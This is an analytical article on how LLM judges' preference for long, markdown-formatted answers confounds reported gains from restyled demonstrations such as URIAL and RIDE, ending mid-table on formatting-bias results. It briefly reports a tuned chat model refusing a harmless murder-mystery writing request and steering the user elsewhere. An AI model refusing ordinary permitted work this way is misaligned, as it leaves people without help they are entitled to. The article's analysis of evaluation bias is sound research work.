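# Judge preference for length and markdown as a confound in measuring gains from restyled demonstrations and data

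## How restyled demonstrations are scored, and why style can mislead the score

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, so it has not yet been taught to answer people. Assistants such as ChatGPT begin as base models and then go through more training, first on example answers and then, usually, on human preferences between answers. That extra training takes a lot of data and computing. From 2023 on, researchers reported that they could get much of its effect with much less work, by putting a handful of polished example answers in the prompt or tidying up the answers in an existing training set. Their evidence is mostly scores, most of which came from other language models. Those models tend to rate long, neatly laid-out answers highly, and these methods produce such answers, so a higher score may partly reflect style.

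### From text predictor to assistant

A base model given only a question may well not answer it. Questions on the web are often followed by more questions, as in an exam paper, and a model that continues text plausibly will sometimes continue it that way. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual failures: the model repeats the question, makes up more questions, adds background instead of replying, or gives an incoherent or unhelpful reply.

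A demonstration is an example question with its answer, placed in the prompt before the real question. It doesn't change the model's weights. But after three answered questions, the most likely continuation of a fourth is another answer, which will probably resemble the earlier ones in length, layout and tone.

Lin and colleagues offer a reason why a little prompting works so well. They took answers from Llama-2-7b-chat, the assistant version of Meta's base model Llama-2-7b, and checked how highly the base model ranked the assistant's choice at each token (a word or piece of a word). Across 1,000 examples, the assistant's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The disagreements were mostly on words like "Thank", "However" and "Remember", which affect style more than factual content. The test somewhat overstates how closely the base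 model matches the assistant, because at every position the base model was given the assistant's answer up to that point. Still, a good demonstration gives a similarly strong hint about how to begin and continue an answer. Lin and colleagues therefore rewrote their example answers in the style of ChatGPT, a method they call URIAL.

What such a rewrite does is easiest to see on a made-up case. Suppose the question is where renewable electricity comes from. A plain answer could be:

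> Solar panels make electricity from sunlight, wind turbines make it from moving air, and hydropower plants make it from falling or flowing water.

A restyled answer with the same facts could be:

> Hello! Happy to help. Here are three common sources of renewable energy:
>
> 1. **Solar energy:** panels make electricity from sunlight.
> 2. **Wind energy:** turbines make electricity from moving air.
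> 3. **Hydropower:** plants make electricity from falling or flowing water.
>
> In short, sunlight, moving air and water can all give us electricity. Is there anything else I can help with?

The restyled version has 56 words, compared with 23 in the original. It also has a friendlier tone and uses markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists. It adds no information about electricity.

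In practice, restyling an answer often adds content as well as changing its style. For example, Lin and colleagues include a question about renewable energy in their prompt. Their plain answer is little more than a list of names, while their restyled answer explains each of five sources, with details such as how people can burn biomass or convert it to fuel.

Reformatting fine-tuning data aims for the same effect. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024) introduces ReAlign, which keeps the questions in a training set and has a language model rewrite the answers into a fixed structure for each kind of task. A model trained on the rewritten answers learns the structure and needs no examples in its prompt.

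### Ratings and win rates

Most questions people ask an assistant have no answer key. Human raters can compare the answers, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers commonly use an LLM judge, a language model that rates answers or picks the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to establish this practice. It found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the pairs where neither side called a tie, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

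A judge can score in two ways. In a pointwise rating, it sees a single answer and gives it a number. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, mostly uses pointwise ratings. It has 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, maths and roleplay, and each question has a follow-up. The judge rates each reply from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average over all 160 replies.

The other way is to show the judge two answers to the same question, one from the tested model and one from a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the tested model wins. AlpacaEval does this on 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what users typed into an early chatbot demo. In its current form, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the judge gives a probability of preferring the tested model's answer, and the score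 is the average:

win rate = (100 / 805) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈₀₅)

Here pᵢ is the judge's probability for instruction i. A model compared with itself gets a win rate of 50%, and swapping the tested model with the baseline turns 70% into 30%.

A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. On the original leaderboard in the *AlpacaEval* documentation, GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. In the table of Dubois and colleagues, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline and a new judge, the GPT-4 entry has a win rate of 23.6%. Pointwise ratings don't need a baseline, but Zheng and colleagues warn that they can miss small differences between two answers and may shift if the judge changes.

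Researchers sometimes also use these scores to choose the demonstrations. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) describes a search over 100 candidate examples for a fourth demonstration, with AlpacaEval used to check that the best candidates did not merely suit MT-Bench. This is a sensible guard against overfitting to MT-Bench's 80 questions, but a weaker one against overfitting to the judge's taste, because both benchmarks usually use a version of GPT-4 as the judge.

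### What a higher score could mean

A base model may score higher with restyled demonstrations than with plain ones for several reasons. Its answers may contain more true and useful information, or they may present the same information in a form that is easier to read. The judge may also simply favor long answers and numbered lists, even when they help nobody. Each of these would raise the same single score, so the score alone can't distinguish between them.

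Zheng and colleagues use the term "verbosity bias" for a judge's tendency to favour a longer answer even when it is less clear or less accurate than a shorter one. This bias is hard to address because the standard MT-Bench prompts list "depth" and "level of detail", which longer answers can provide, among the factors to consider. The prompt for comparing two answers also includes an instruction to ignore length, but the basic prompt for rating a single answer does not.

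The overlap between the style instructions and the scoring criteria is even closer in the URIAL work. The prompt that Lin and colleagues give the base model asks for answers that are "well-structured", detailed and engaging in tone. For ordinary questions, their judge then rates each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, factuality, clarity, depth and engagement. The last three ratings depend on how well-structured, detailed and engaging the answer is. These criteria are reasonable, since people do want clear and detailed answers. But a model that follows the style instructions is more or less bound to gain on those three ratings, so a gain there is weak evidence that the model has become a better source of information.

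AlpacaEval scores are very sensitive to how much a model writes, as Dubois and colleagues showed by changing only the instructions given to GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is the AlpacaEval baseline, so it scores 50% against itself. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when they asked it to answer with as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be as concise as it could while still giving the necessary information. The test can't establish how much of this 41-point spread is bias, because a detailed answer usually does contain more information than a concise one, and some readers would want it.

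### Confounder or mediator

Papers in this area commonly call length a confounder, meaning a factor that influences both the thing tested and the outcome and so distorts the link between them. If a team tried restyled demonstrations mostly on travel questions and plain ones mostly on arithmetic, topic would be a confounder, because it would influence both which prompt a question got and how the answer scored. Comparing average scores would then mix the effect of the prompt with the effect of the topic, though adjusting for topic would help. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench avoid this problem by asking every system the same questions.

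Length is usually a mediator, a factor through which the thing being tested affects the outcome. The restyled demonstrations cause the model to write more, and the judge gives the longer answer a higher score. Dubois and colleagues refer to known "confounders" in their abstract, but in their causal diagram they treat length as an undesirable mediator. Their length-control method estimates what the preference would be if both answers were equally long.

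Adjusting for a confounder improves an estimate, but adjusting for a mediator changes what is being estimated. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation of how education affects women's risk of breast cancer. Educated women appear to have a risk 13 percentage points higher after adjustment for smoking, but the difference is only 2 points without it. In the simulation, education makes women less likely to smoke, and smoking raises the risk, so adjusting for smoking removes part of education's protective effect. The unadjusted 2 points is therefore the correct estimate of education's total effect. Adjustment can be appropriate for estimating education's direct effect, meaning its effect by routes other than smoking, given some assumptions.

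The same split applies to restyling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new demonstrations raise a win rate by 10 points and that 6 of those points come from extra length. The total effect is 10 points and the direct effect is 4. Both figures are correct, but they serve different purposes. A company needs the total effect if it wants to know how the judge will score its assistant's answers as users will see them. A researcher who claims that demonstrations draw out knowledge the base model already had should care more about the direct effect, because otherwise the judge's preference for length would count as support for the claim.

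Smit and colleagues stress that controlling for a mediator can move the estimated gain in either direction. For example, if a restyled prompt made answers shorter and the judge penalized short answers, length control would make the prompt look better than the raw score did.

An important assumption behind a direct effect is that no unmeasured factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. This may not hold here, because a model's knowledge of a topic plausibly makes its answers both longer and better. Adjusting for length may then remove some of the credit for knowledge.

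In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split an answer's quality into "desirability", which covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which grows with length. With GPT-4 as the judge, answers that GPT-4 had written to be detailed beat its ordinary answers, which beat concise ones. But when they repeated the same answer three times, it won less than half the time against the single copy. Answers they had prompted GPT-4 to fill with broad, unrelated details also lost. They conclude that length raises the win rate mainly because longer answers carry more information.

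If that's right, length is partly a proxy for something readers want, and correcting for it also removes credit for some real merit. The evidence is limited, though. A judge that rejects an answer pasted three times could still reward a well-written summary that repeats the list above it. Information is also measured by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question, so a confidently stated fabrication can score as high as a fact.

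### Judges, users and correctness

Much of the disagreement over restyling comes from treating three questions as one: whether LLM judges like the answers more, whether users like them more, and whether they are more often correct.

Ratings and win rates measure what judges like, even if they like it for a bad reason, and are indirect evidence of what users like. The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts is encouraging, but that average includes pairs of models that differ greatly in quality. When Zheng and colleagues broke the figure down, agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Two prompts on the same base model may well be closely matched, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

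A judge's preference is an even less direct measure of correctness. On ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. Adding a reference solution to the prompt cut this to 3. Using human judges may not solve the problem, since crowd-workers also often favour style over factuality, according to the *AlpacaEval* documentation. Testing whether restyling makes answers more correct requires questions whose answers can be marked right or wrong without relying on a judge's taste.

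Zheng and colleagues found an early sign of how far a model's preference scores can diverge from its knowledge scores. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-7B on conversations that users had shared publicly, once on a selection of about 3,000 and once on the full set. They then scored both models on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | MT-Bench (1–10) | MMLU (% correct) |
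|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, no fine-tuning | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| Fine-tuned on the small selection | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the full set | 6.00 | 47.1 |

The small selection more than doubled the judge's MT-Bench score but barely changed the MMLU result. Some of that jump is surely a real gain for users, because a base model that rambles or repeats itself is of little use. Going from the small selection to the full set raised MMLU by almost ten points but the MT-Bench score by only 0.05, which is harder to explain.

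## Reported gains from restyled demonstrations, and the length of the answers

Lin and colleagues report the average length of each system's answers beside its scores, as does the paper on RIDE, a later method that builds on URIAL. Readers can therefore check how closely length and score rise together. In both papers, the prompts that score better usually produce longer answers, but there are some exceptions, and the pattern depends heavily on which prompts one compares.

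### The URIAL prompt

URIAL puts the same 671-word prompt in front of every question. It opens with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), which Lin and colleagues adapted from Llama-2-chat's. These instructions ask for structure, detail and an engaging tone, tell the model to be honest and harmless, and allow it to refuse. Three example questions follow. One asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, one asks the model to play a detective who must get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the last is the renewable energy question.

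The detective and energy answers share a template. Each opens with a greeting and an introduction to a list of five or six numbered points. Each point has a short label, a colon and some details. A closing paragraph leads to an offer of more help. Lin and colleagues chose the list format because ChatGPT and similar assistants use it so often, which they suspect results from training on human preferences. The torture answer has no list and consists of sympathy, a refusal, a suggestion to talk to someone or report the crime, and a warning against violence.

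The choice of example questions seems to matter little if the style stays the same. When Lin and colleagues used three other restyled examples, the base model Mistral-7b scored 4.64 out of 5 instead of 4.63, and its answers averaged 186 words both times.

### A rubric with style in it

These scores come from just-eval-instruct, a test that Lin and colleagues assembled from existing datasets. It has 800 ordinary questions and 200 designed to draw out harmful answers. GPT-4 rates answers to the ordinary questions on five qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and engagement, and ChatGPT rates answers to the other 200 on safety. The headline score is the unweighted average of all six ratings, so engagement counts as much as factuality.

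Lin and colleagues wanted separate ratings because they thought a single verdict could hide a preference for long or polite answers. This is an improvement, since readers can see where a gain comes from. But clarity, depth and engagement overlap with URIAL's style instructions, as the rubric's wording shows. GPT-4 rates clarity by "how well-structured" the answer is and depth by its "level of detail and thoroughness". For engagement, a 5 means that the answer is "human-like in its tone" and a 1 means that it is robotic or boring.

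In one example from the appendix, Mistral-7b-Instruct, the fine-tuned version of Mistral-7b, wrongly answered that Facebook had not changed its company name. Using the rubric, GPT-4 gave the answer 1 for both factuality and helpfulness but 5 for clarity, which is reasonable if the ratings are meant to be separate.

In the other, less reassuring case, a larger base model, Llama-2-70b, used the URIAL prompt to answer a request for a fresh twist in a murder mystery. It listed ten ideas, but the last five differ only in whether the killer turns out to be someone previously considered a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. GPT-4 praised the answer's variety and gave it 5 on every aspect, including factuality, even though it noted that the answer contained no factual information.

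### Where the gain comes from

The main results look like this, with lengths rounded to whole words:

| Model and prompt | Score (1–5) | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, no examples | 2.90 | 162 |
| Llama-2-7b, plain examples | 3.18 | 87 |
| Llama-2-7b, retrieved examples | 3.72 | 157 |
| Llama-2-7b, URIAL with three examples | 4.33 | 200 |
| Llama-2-7b, URIAL with eight examples | 4.37 | 179 |
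| Llama-2-7b-chat (tuned) | 4.47 | 247 |
| Mistral-7b, URIAL with three examples | 4.63 | 186 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct (tuned) | 4.44 | 155 |
| Llama-2-70b, no examples | 3.33 | 167 |
| Llama-2-70b, URIAL with one example | 4.62 | 155 |
| Llama-2-70b, URIAL with three examples | 4.74 | 171 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat (tuned) | 4.67 | 258 |

The retrieved examples are answered questions similar to the one at hand, which a search program finds in a large collection.

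Going from plain examples to URIAL raises Llama-2-7b's score by 1.15 points and makes its answers 2.3 times as long. URIAL also adds the system prompt, so the 1.15 points belong to the whole package and not to restyling alone. The separate ratings show what the gain consists of:

| Aspect | Plain examples | URIAL | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1.97 | 4.29 | 33% |
| Engagement | 3.23 | 4.65 | 20% |
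| Depth | 2.67 | 3.88 | 17% |
| Helpfulness | 3.32 | 4.22 | 13% |
| Factuality | 3.56 | 4.16 | 9% |
| Clarity | 4.33 | 4.81 | 7% |

A third of the gain comes from safety scores, and length probably has little to do with that part. The URIAL prompt includes an example of a refusal, and ChatGPT scores refusals highly on safety. Refusing is a useful change in behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the model has gained knowledge.

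Engagement, depth and clarity, the ratings that overlap most with the template, account for 45% of the gain. Helpfulness and factuality account for the remaining 22%. Some of that 22% may be a halo effect, because GPT-4 gives all five ratings in one reply, without a reference answer, and a polished answer could easily look more accurate. Still, a rise of 0.6 points in factuality is not small, and part of it may well be real, since an answer that wanders off or breaks down has more chances to be wrong.

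Depth ratings closely track answer length. Lin and colleagues point out that plain examples improved every rating except depth, and those examples also cut the average answer from 162 words to 87. They tried two sizes of URIAL prompt on each base model, and on every model the prompt that produced longer answers got the higher depth rating. On Llama-2-7b, for example, going from three examples to eight shortened the answers by 21 words and lowered depth from 3.88 to 3.68. Every other rating fell too except safety, which rose enough to lift the average.

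### Shorter answers that scored higher

Length alone can't explain the scores. In the first two rows of the results, Llama-2-7b wrote nearly twice as much with no examples as with plain ones, but scored lower. One would expect this if many of the extra words were repetition or made-up questions, the usual failures of a base model.

Llama-2-70b is a stronger counterexample. One restyled example, together with the system prompt, raised its score from 3.33 to 4.62 while its answers became 7% shorter. With three examples, it scored 4.74 with answers of 171 words, compared with 4.67 and 258 words for the tuned chat model.

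That last lead is small, and half of it comes from helpfulness, likely because the chat model sometimes refused harmless requests. When given the murder mystery question, it warned that such stories can have a negative impact on people and suggested a scavenger hunt or a writing workshop instead. GPT-4 gave this refusal 1 for both helpfulness and depth, even though it ran to three paragraphs. Such refusals add to the average length and lower the score.

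The Llama-2-70b results show that GPT-4 doesn't simply prefer longer answers, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding that answers padded with repetition or unrelated text lose more often than they win. The results count against length as the explanation for the reported gains, but style could still explain them. URIAL encourages numbered lists and a friendly tone at any length, and the table doesn't report formatting.

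### What people preferred

Lin and colleagues also showed human annotators pairs of answers to 100 questions from the test and asked which was better.

| Pair | URIAL better | Tuned model better | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b with URIAL against Mistral-7b-Instruct | 20.0% | 8.9% | 71.1% |
| Llama-2-70b with URIAL against Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.5% | 8.4% | 75.1% |

When the annotators had a preference, they chose URIAL over the tuned model about two-thirds of the time, both for Mistral, where URIAL's answers were 20% longer over the whole test, and for Llama-2-70b, where they were a third shorter. This is mildly encouraging, because annotators who simply preferred longer answers would have favoured the tuned model for Llama-2-70b.

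The samples are small, however. If each question got one vote, a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 9 about one time in sixteen. The more important limitation is that both comparisons set URIAL against tuned models, not plain examples, so they can't show whether people like what restyling adds.

The annotators agreed with the GPT-based judgements 87.8% of the time and approved 94.1% of GPT-4's explanations for its ratings. The approval rate is weaker evidence of the judge's reliability, because people may accept a plausible explanation for a score they wouldn't have given themselves. Just-eval-instruct is the URIAL team's own test, but other researchers have since tried URIAL on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

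### How RIDE chooses and rewrites its examples

Lin and colleagues wrote their examples by hand and didn't measure which features of the style mattered. Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, set out to do so. They introduced a measure called value impact. The base model first answers a question without any example and then answers it again with one example in the prompt, and a judge rates both answers. For a given aspect, such as depth:

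value impact = average over all test questions of (rating with the example − rating without it)

A positive value means the example helps. Hua and colleagues used 50 questions from just-eval-instruct for this. Their candidate examples came from UltraChat, a large collection of chatbot dialogues, and SORRY-Bench, a dataset for testing refusals.

They then tried to work out what made the best candidate for each aspect good. The winner on helpfulness and clarity was a numbered guide to making coffee in a French press. The winner on depth was a long letter to a landlord about a broken window, and the winner on engagement was a list of bands with a friendly sentence at each end. They drew four features from these and two refusals: length, a human-like tone, a three-part structure (introduction, list, summary), and refusing while still offering useful advice. This step does little more than suggest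 hypotheses, because the letter and the coffee guide differ in far more than style.

The next experiment is much better, because it changes the style of the same examples. Hua and colleagues took the 20 UltraChat examples with the highest value impact and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in several ways. The "combined" prompt asks for an opening sentence, a list with "lengthy and sufficiently detailed" entries, a summary with further explanation and, where it suits, a human-like tone. These are the average value impacts:

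| Rewrite | Helpfulness | Factuality | Depth | Engagement | Clarity | Average with safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.19 | −0.56 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Longer | 1.60 | 1.37 | 0.42 | −1.47 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Three-part | 1.19 | 1.18 | −0.42 | −1.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Human-like tone | 1.24 | 1.25 | −0.57 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| All three combined | 1.69 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

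Making the examples longer adds only 0.19 to the average, while a human-like tone adds 0.36 and the combined style adds 0.84. Depth, engagement and clarity account for 61% of the combined style's gain. Excluding safety, the same three account for 67% of URIAL's gain over plain examples, so the two papers' results are roughly similar.

Oddly, every rewrite raised the value impact on helpfulness by more than 0.9, even when it changed only the tone. GPT-4o may have been improving the answers in ways that the style labels don't capture. The coffee guide in the final RIDE prompt did gain content. The original says to heat the water to just below boiling, whereas the rewrite gives a temperature of around 200°F, explains why one should pour slowly, and adds a closing paragraph that repeats the steps.

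In interpreting the experiment, Hua and colleagues describe restyling as an intervention that changes style and leaves content alone, and their causal diagram includes only content, style and the resulting scores. The coffee guide suggests that restyling also changes content slightly. The diagram also leaves out the length of the model's own answers, so it can't separate the direct effect of style from its effect through length.

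Examples of refusals needed a different rewrite. The combined style reduced the SORRY-Bench examples' effect on safety from 1.93 to 0.31, while a rewrite that refuses, gives a reason and then offers safe advice raised it to 2.19.

Finally, Hua and colleagues searched for combinations of three examples with the highest value impact and kept three of them:

- the *factuality set*, with three ordinary examples in the combined style
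- the *uniform set*, with two ordinary examples and one refusal example, all in the combined style
- the *hybrid set*, with two ordinary examples in the combined style and one in the refusal style

Hua and colleagues also ran the same rewriting and search on examples picked at random. The random sets had 92% to 93% of the value impact of the chosen ones (for the factuality set, 1.21 against 1.32). A more natural reading of this result is that ranking the examples first helps a bit, and that rewriting and combining them account for most of the gain, though Hua and colleagues conclude that the ranking is necessary.

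GPT-4o rewrote the examples, supplied the ratings used to select them and judged the final tests. Any bias it has toward markdown or a chatty tone could therefore affect all three steps. Hua and colleagues kept the 50 selection questions out of the final test, but that doesn't remove this risk. They acknowledge that an LLM judge may reward some styles more than people would, and they call for human evaluation.

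### Did RIDE's answers improve without getting longer?

RIDE's main comparison is with URIAL, on the base models Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7b and OLMo-7B. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5, even on AlpacaEval, where win rates are more usual. The largest gains were 0.22 on AlpacaEval and 0.10 on just-eval-instruct, both with Mistral. (The abstract has these two the wrong way round.) Hua and colleagues argue that RIDE improves the answers without lengthening them. Their AlpacaEval results, set against URIAL's, are as follows:

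| Base model | RIDE set | Change in score | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | Factuality | +0.22 | +41% |
| Mistral-7b | Uniform | +0.18 | +41% |
| Mistral-7b | Hybrid | +0.13 | +28% |
| Llama-2-7b | Factuality | +0.09 | +10% |
| Llama-2-7b | Uniform | +0.01 | +11% |
| Llama-2-7b | Hybrid | −0.01 | +2% |
| OLMo-7B | Factuality | +0.06 | +3% |
| OLMo-7B | Uniform | +0.05 | −2% |
| OLMo-7B | Hybrid | +0.04 | −6% |

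The claim doesn't hold up for Mistral and Llama-2. Hua and colleagues support it mainly by comparing RIDE's own sets with each other. The factuality set outscored the uniform set, but its answers were shorter by only one and a half words on Llama-2 and half a word on Mistral. The factuality set's answers were longer than URIAL's on all three models, and its gains over URIAL were larger on the models where it added more length.

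The evidence is stronger for OLMo, where the uniform and hybrid sets beat URIAL with slightly shorter answers, but those gains are only 0.05 and 0.04. OLMo can take in only 2,048 tokens, so Hua and colleagues had to cut points from the lists in their examples, which may be why the answers were shorter.

Across the nine rows, the change in score correlates with the change in length at about 0.89, and a straight line fitted to them predicts a gain of roughly 0.03 when length is unchanged. This estimate is very rough because the rows come from only three models and share three URIAL baselines. It agrees with the nearest to an equal-length comparison in the just-eval-instruct results, where the hybrid set on Llama-2 scored 4.16 at 238 words and URIAL scored 4.15 at 240 words.

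The separate ratings also show a larger gain in depth than in factuality. In the largest gain, on Mistral, depth rose by 0.48 and factuality by 0.07. This is hard to see in *RIDE* because Hua and colleagues call the average of all five ratings other than safety "factuality". On the rating for factual accuracy itself, their factuality set scored lower than URIAL in four of six comparisons (Llama-2 and OLMo, on both AlpacaEval and just-eval-instruct), though it scored higher on depth in all six.

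So RIDE's lead over URIAL seems to come mostly from longer and more detailed answers. But URIAL is itself a restyled prompt, and the comparison with unrestyled examples gives much stronger evidence for restyling. On just-eval-instruct, Llama-2 scored 3.31 with three high-impact examples left in their original style and 4.16 with the hybrid set, while its answers grew by only 6%, from 225 words to 238. More than a third of that 0.85-point gain comes from safety, and the search may also have helped, but the extra length is unlikely to explain much of it.

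The extra length that seems to come with restyling depends heavily on what counts as plain. In Lin and colleagues' URIAL experiments, plain examples led to answers of 87 words, while the plain examples in *RIDE* led to answers of 225 words, probably because UltraChat's answers are already long. Hua and colleagues also ran Llama-2 with URIAL's system prompt and no examples, and it scored 2.98 at 212 words. Adding URIAL's three examples raised this to 4.15 at 240 words. The examples therefore account for most of URIAL's effect, and the system prompt has little effect alone.

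### MT-Bench and the objective questions

On MT-Bench's 10-point scale, the factuality set beat URIAL by 0.23 on Llama-2, 0.28 on Mistral and 0.32 on OLMo. The uniform set scored slightly below URIAL on all three models. Hua and colleagues don't give answer lengths for this test, but they do give scores by category. On Mistral, the factuality set improved scores in humanities, science, writing and roleplay, made no difference in maths or reasoning, and lowered scores in coding and extraction (pulling facts out of a text). One would expect this pattern from better presentation. Llama-2 showed a different pattern, with gains in maths and reasoning and a loss in humanities. Each category has only ten questions, so either pattern is weak evidence by itself.

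Hua and colleagues also picked out the MT-Bench questions with definite answers, such as calculations, and had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mark each reply as true, false or uncertain.

| Base model | Correct with URIAL | Correct with RIDE's factuality set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 20.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7b | 32.5% | 42.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 30.0% | 35.0% |

Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that RIDE improves reasoning and doesn't just produce the longer answers the judge prefers. This is the right kind of test, and all three models scored higher. But the percentages for each turn are all multiples of 5, which suggests about 20 questions with two turns each. If so, the gains are only three, four and two extra correct answers out of 40, which could easily be luck. Hua and colleagues also don't mention giving Claude reference solutions, and Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4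 often accepted wrong maths answers without them.

### Reading the two columns together

Because the researchers chose the prompts and kept the questions the same, these tables are good evidence that restyled examples raise the judge's scores and equally good evidence that they often change the length of the answers. The tables can't establish whether the change in length causes any of the rise in scores, since useful explanations and padding both make answers longer. The effect of formatting is even harder to assess, because neither paper counts headings, bold text or bullets.

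The exceptions are no more decisive. If a judge added 0.1 points for every 50 extra words (an invented figure), the tuned Llama-2-70b-chat would have received a bonus of about 0.17 over its base model with URIAL. URIAL scored 0.07 higher, so its lead without that bonus would have been about 0.24.

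## Experiments that change an answer's length or formatting but not its content

URIAL and RIDE changed the prompt, which changed both the content and the style of the model's answers. Researchers can instead change only the length or layout of a finished answer and have the judge compare the two versions. If the content stays the same, a consistent preference for one version is a preference for style. Most judges tested this way favour markdown, often strongly. Their preferences about length vary much more, and the newest judges tend to penalise padded answers.

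### How a paired edit works

A language model usually edits the answer. To test length, it adds sentences that repeat the existing content. To test formatting, it turns prose into headings, bold text and lists, or removes such formatting. The judge should then compare the original and edited answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. A judge that picks the first answer both times has picked each version once, so its preference for first place cancels out.

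Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the new list in front of the old one. A judge failed if it called the longer answer better. GPT-4 failed much less often than the other judges, though Zheng and colleagues concluded that all of the judges may be prone to this error. As a check, they also compared identical answers, and the judges correctly called a tie.

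A failure rate counts mistakes in one direction only. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used a score that can also show a preference for the plainer version:

bias score = share of comparisons where the judge prefers the version with the feature − share where it prefers the other version

The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the version with markdown or extra length, minus the share in which it prefers the other version. It runs from −1 to +1, and ties count toward neither share. If there are no ties, a score of +0.76 means the judge chose the markdown version 88% of the time.

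### Five judges and two versions of the same answer

Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. The questions covered maths, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions, ten of each. Five judges saw every pair in both orders and could call a tie, which was the correct verdict. Another 50 pairs tested length, with short versions averaging 64 words and long ones 178.

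| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Soumik concludes that style bias is far larger than verbosity bias for every judge. That is true of Claude and the two Gemini models, but Llama's length score is slightly higher than its markdown score, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's length score of +0.40 is not small. The length scores are also less reliable, because in 16 of the 50 pairs the version meant to be an expansion came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the original counted as the longer answer.

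In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut one answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was more complete. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So Claude and GPT-4o, which showed no preference for padded answers, still favoured longer answers when the extra length added content.

Position made almost no difference in this study, with scores of 0.04 or less, but the test used identical answers, which judges have long been able to recognise as a tie. On MT-Bench, however, where the answers differ, GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21% when Soumik reversed the order and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. Showing pairs in both orders is therefore still worthwhile, at least with judges of that generation.

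The preference for markdown also depends on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the markdown version of every maths answer, but on creative writing Gemini's score fell to +0.25 and Claude's to zero. GPT-4o was close to neutral on average, but it scored +0.40 on factual questions and −0.45 on creative writing. These figures are rough because each subject had only ten questions, but the general pattern makes sense, since a bulleted list suits a set of facts better than a story.

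### Do people share the preference for markdown?

If markdown makes an answer easier to use, a judge may be right to prefer it. To check this, Soumik and one volunteer each looked at 30 of the pairs with the markdown rendered and chose the version they would rather read and use.

| Who chose | Markdown version | Prose version |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, combined | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
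| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |

Llama rated about a quarter of the pairs as ties, which hides part of the gap between it and the human raters. Excluding ties, Llama chose markdown about 96% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time, which matches the human figure.

This human check is very small. Two people, one of whom had designed the study, each judged the same 30 pairs. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance. A third volunteer picked the first answer every time, and Soumik excluded those responses. He gives a margin of error of 13 percentage points for the human figure, but that treats the 60 verdicts as independent and doesn't account for differences between these two people and readers in general.

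Still, 57% and 97% are far apart. A more likely weakness is that the two percentages may not measure how strong a preference is. People who barely care about the format but have to choose will split roughly evenly, while a judge with an equally slight preference might choose the same format every time. The check is decent evidence that four of the judges are more consistent about markdown than people are, but weaker evidence that their preference is stronger.

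### Bold text, lists, emojis and "Sure"

Soumik's edit changes all the formatting at once, whereas Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested one feature at a time. They collected answers from seven chat models, removed a single feature such as bold text, and had judges compare the original with the stripped version, using 200 pairs per feature. The judges were GPT-4 Turbo and six open models, most of them reward models, which score answers during training as a stand-in for human preferences.

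The table shows how often each judge preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half and rounding to whole percentages. A neutral judge would score 50%.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 87% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99% | 89% | 97% | 75% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 94% | 71% | 85% |
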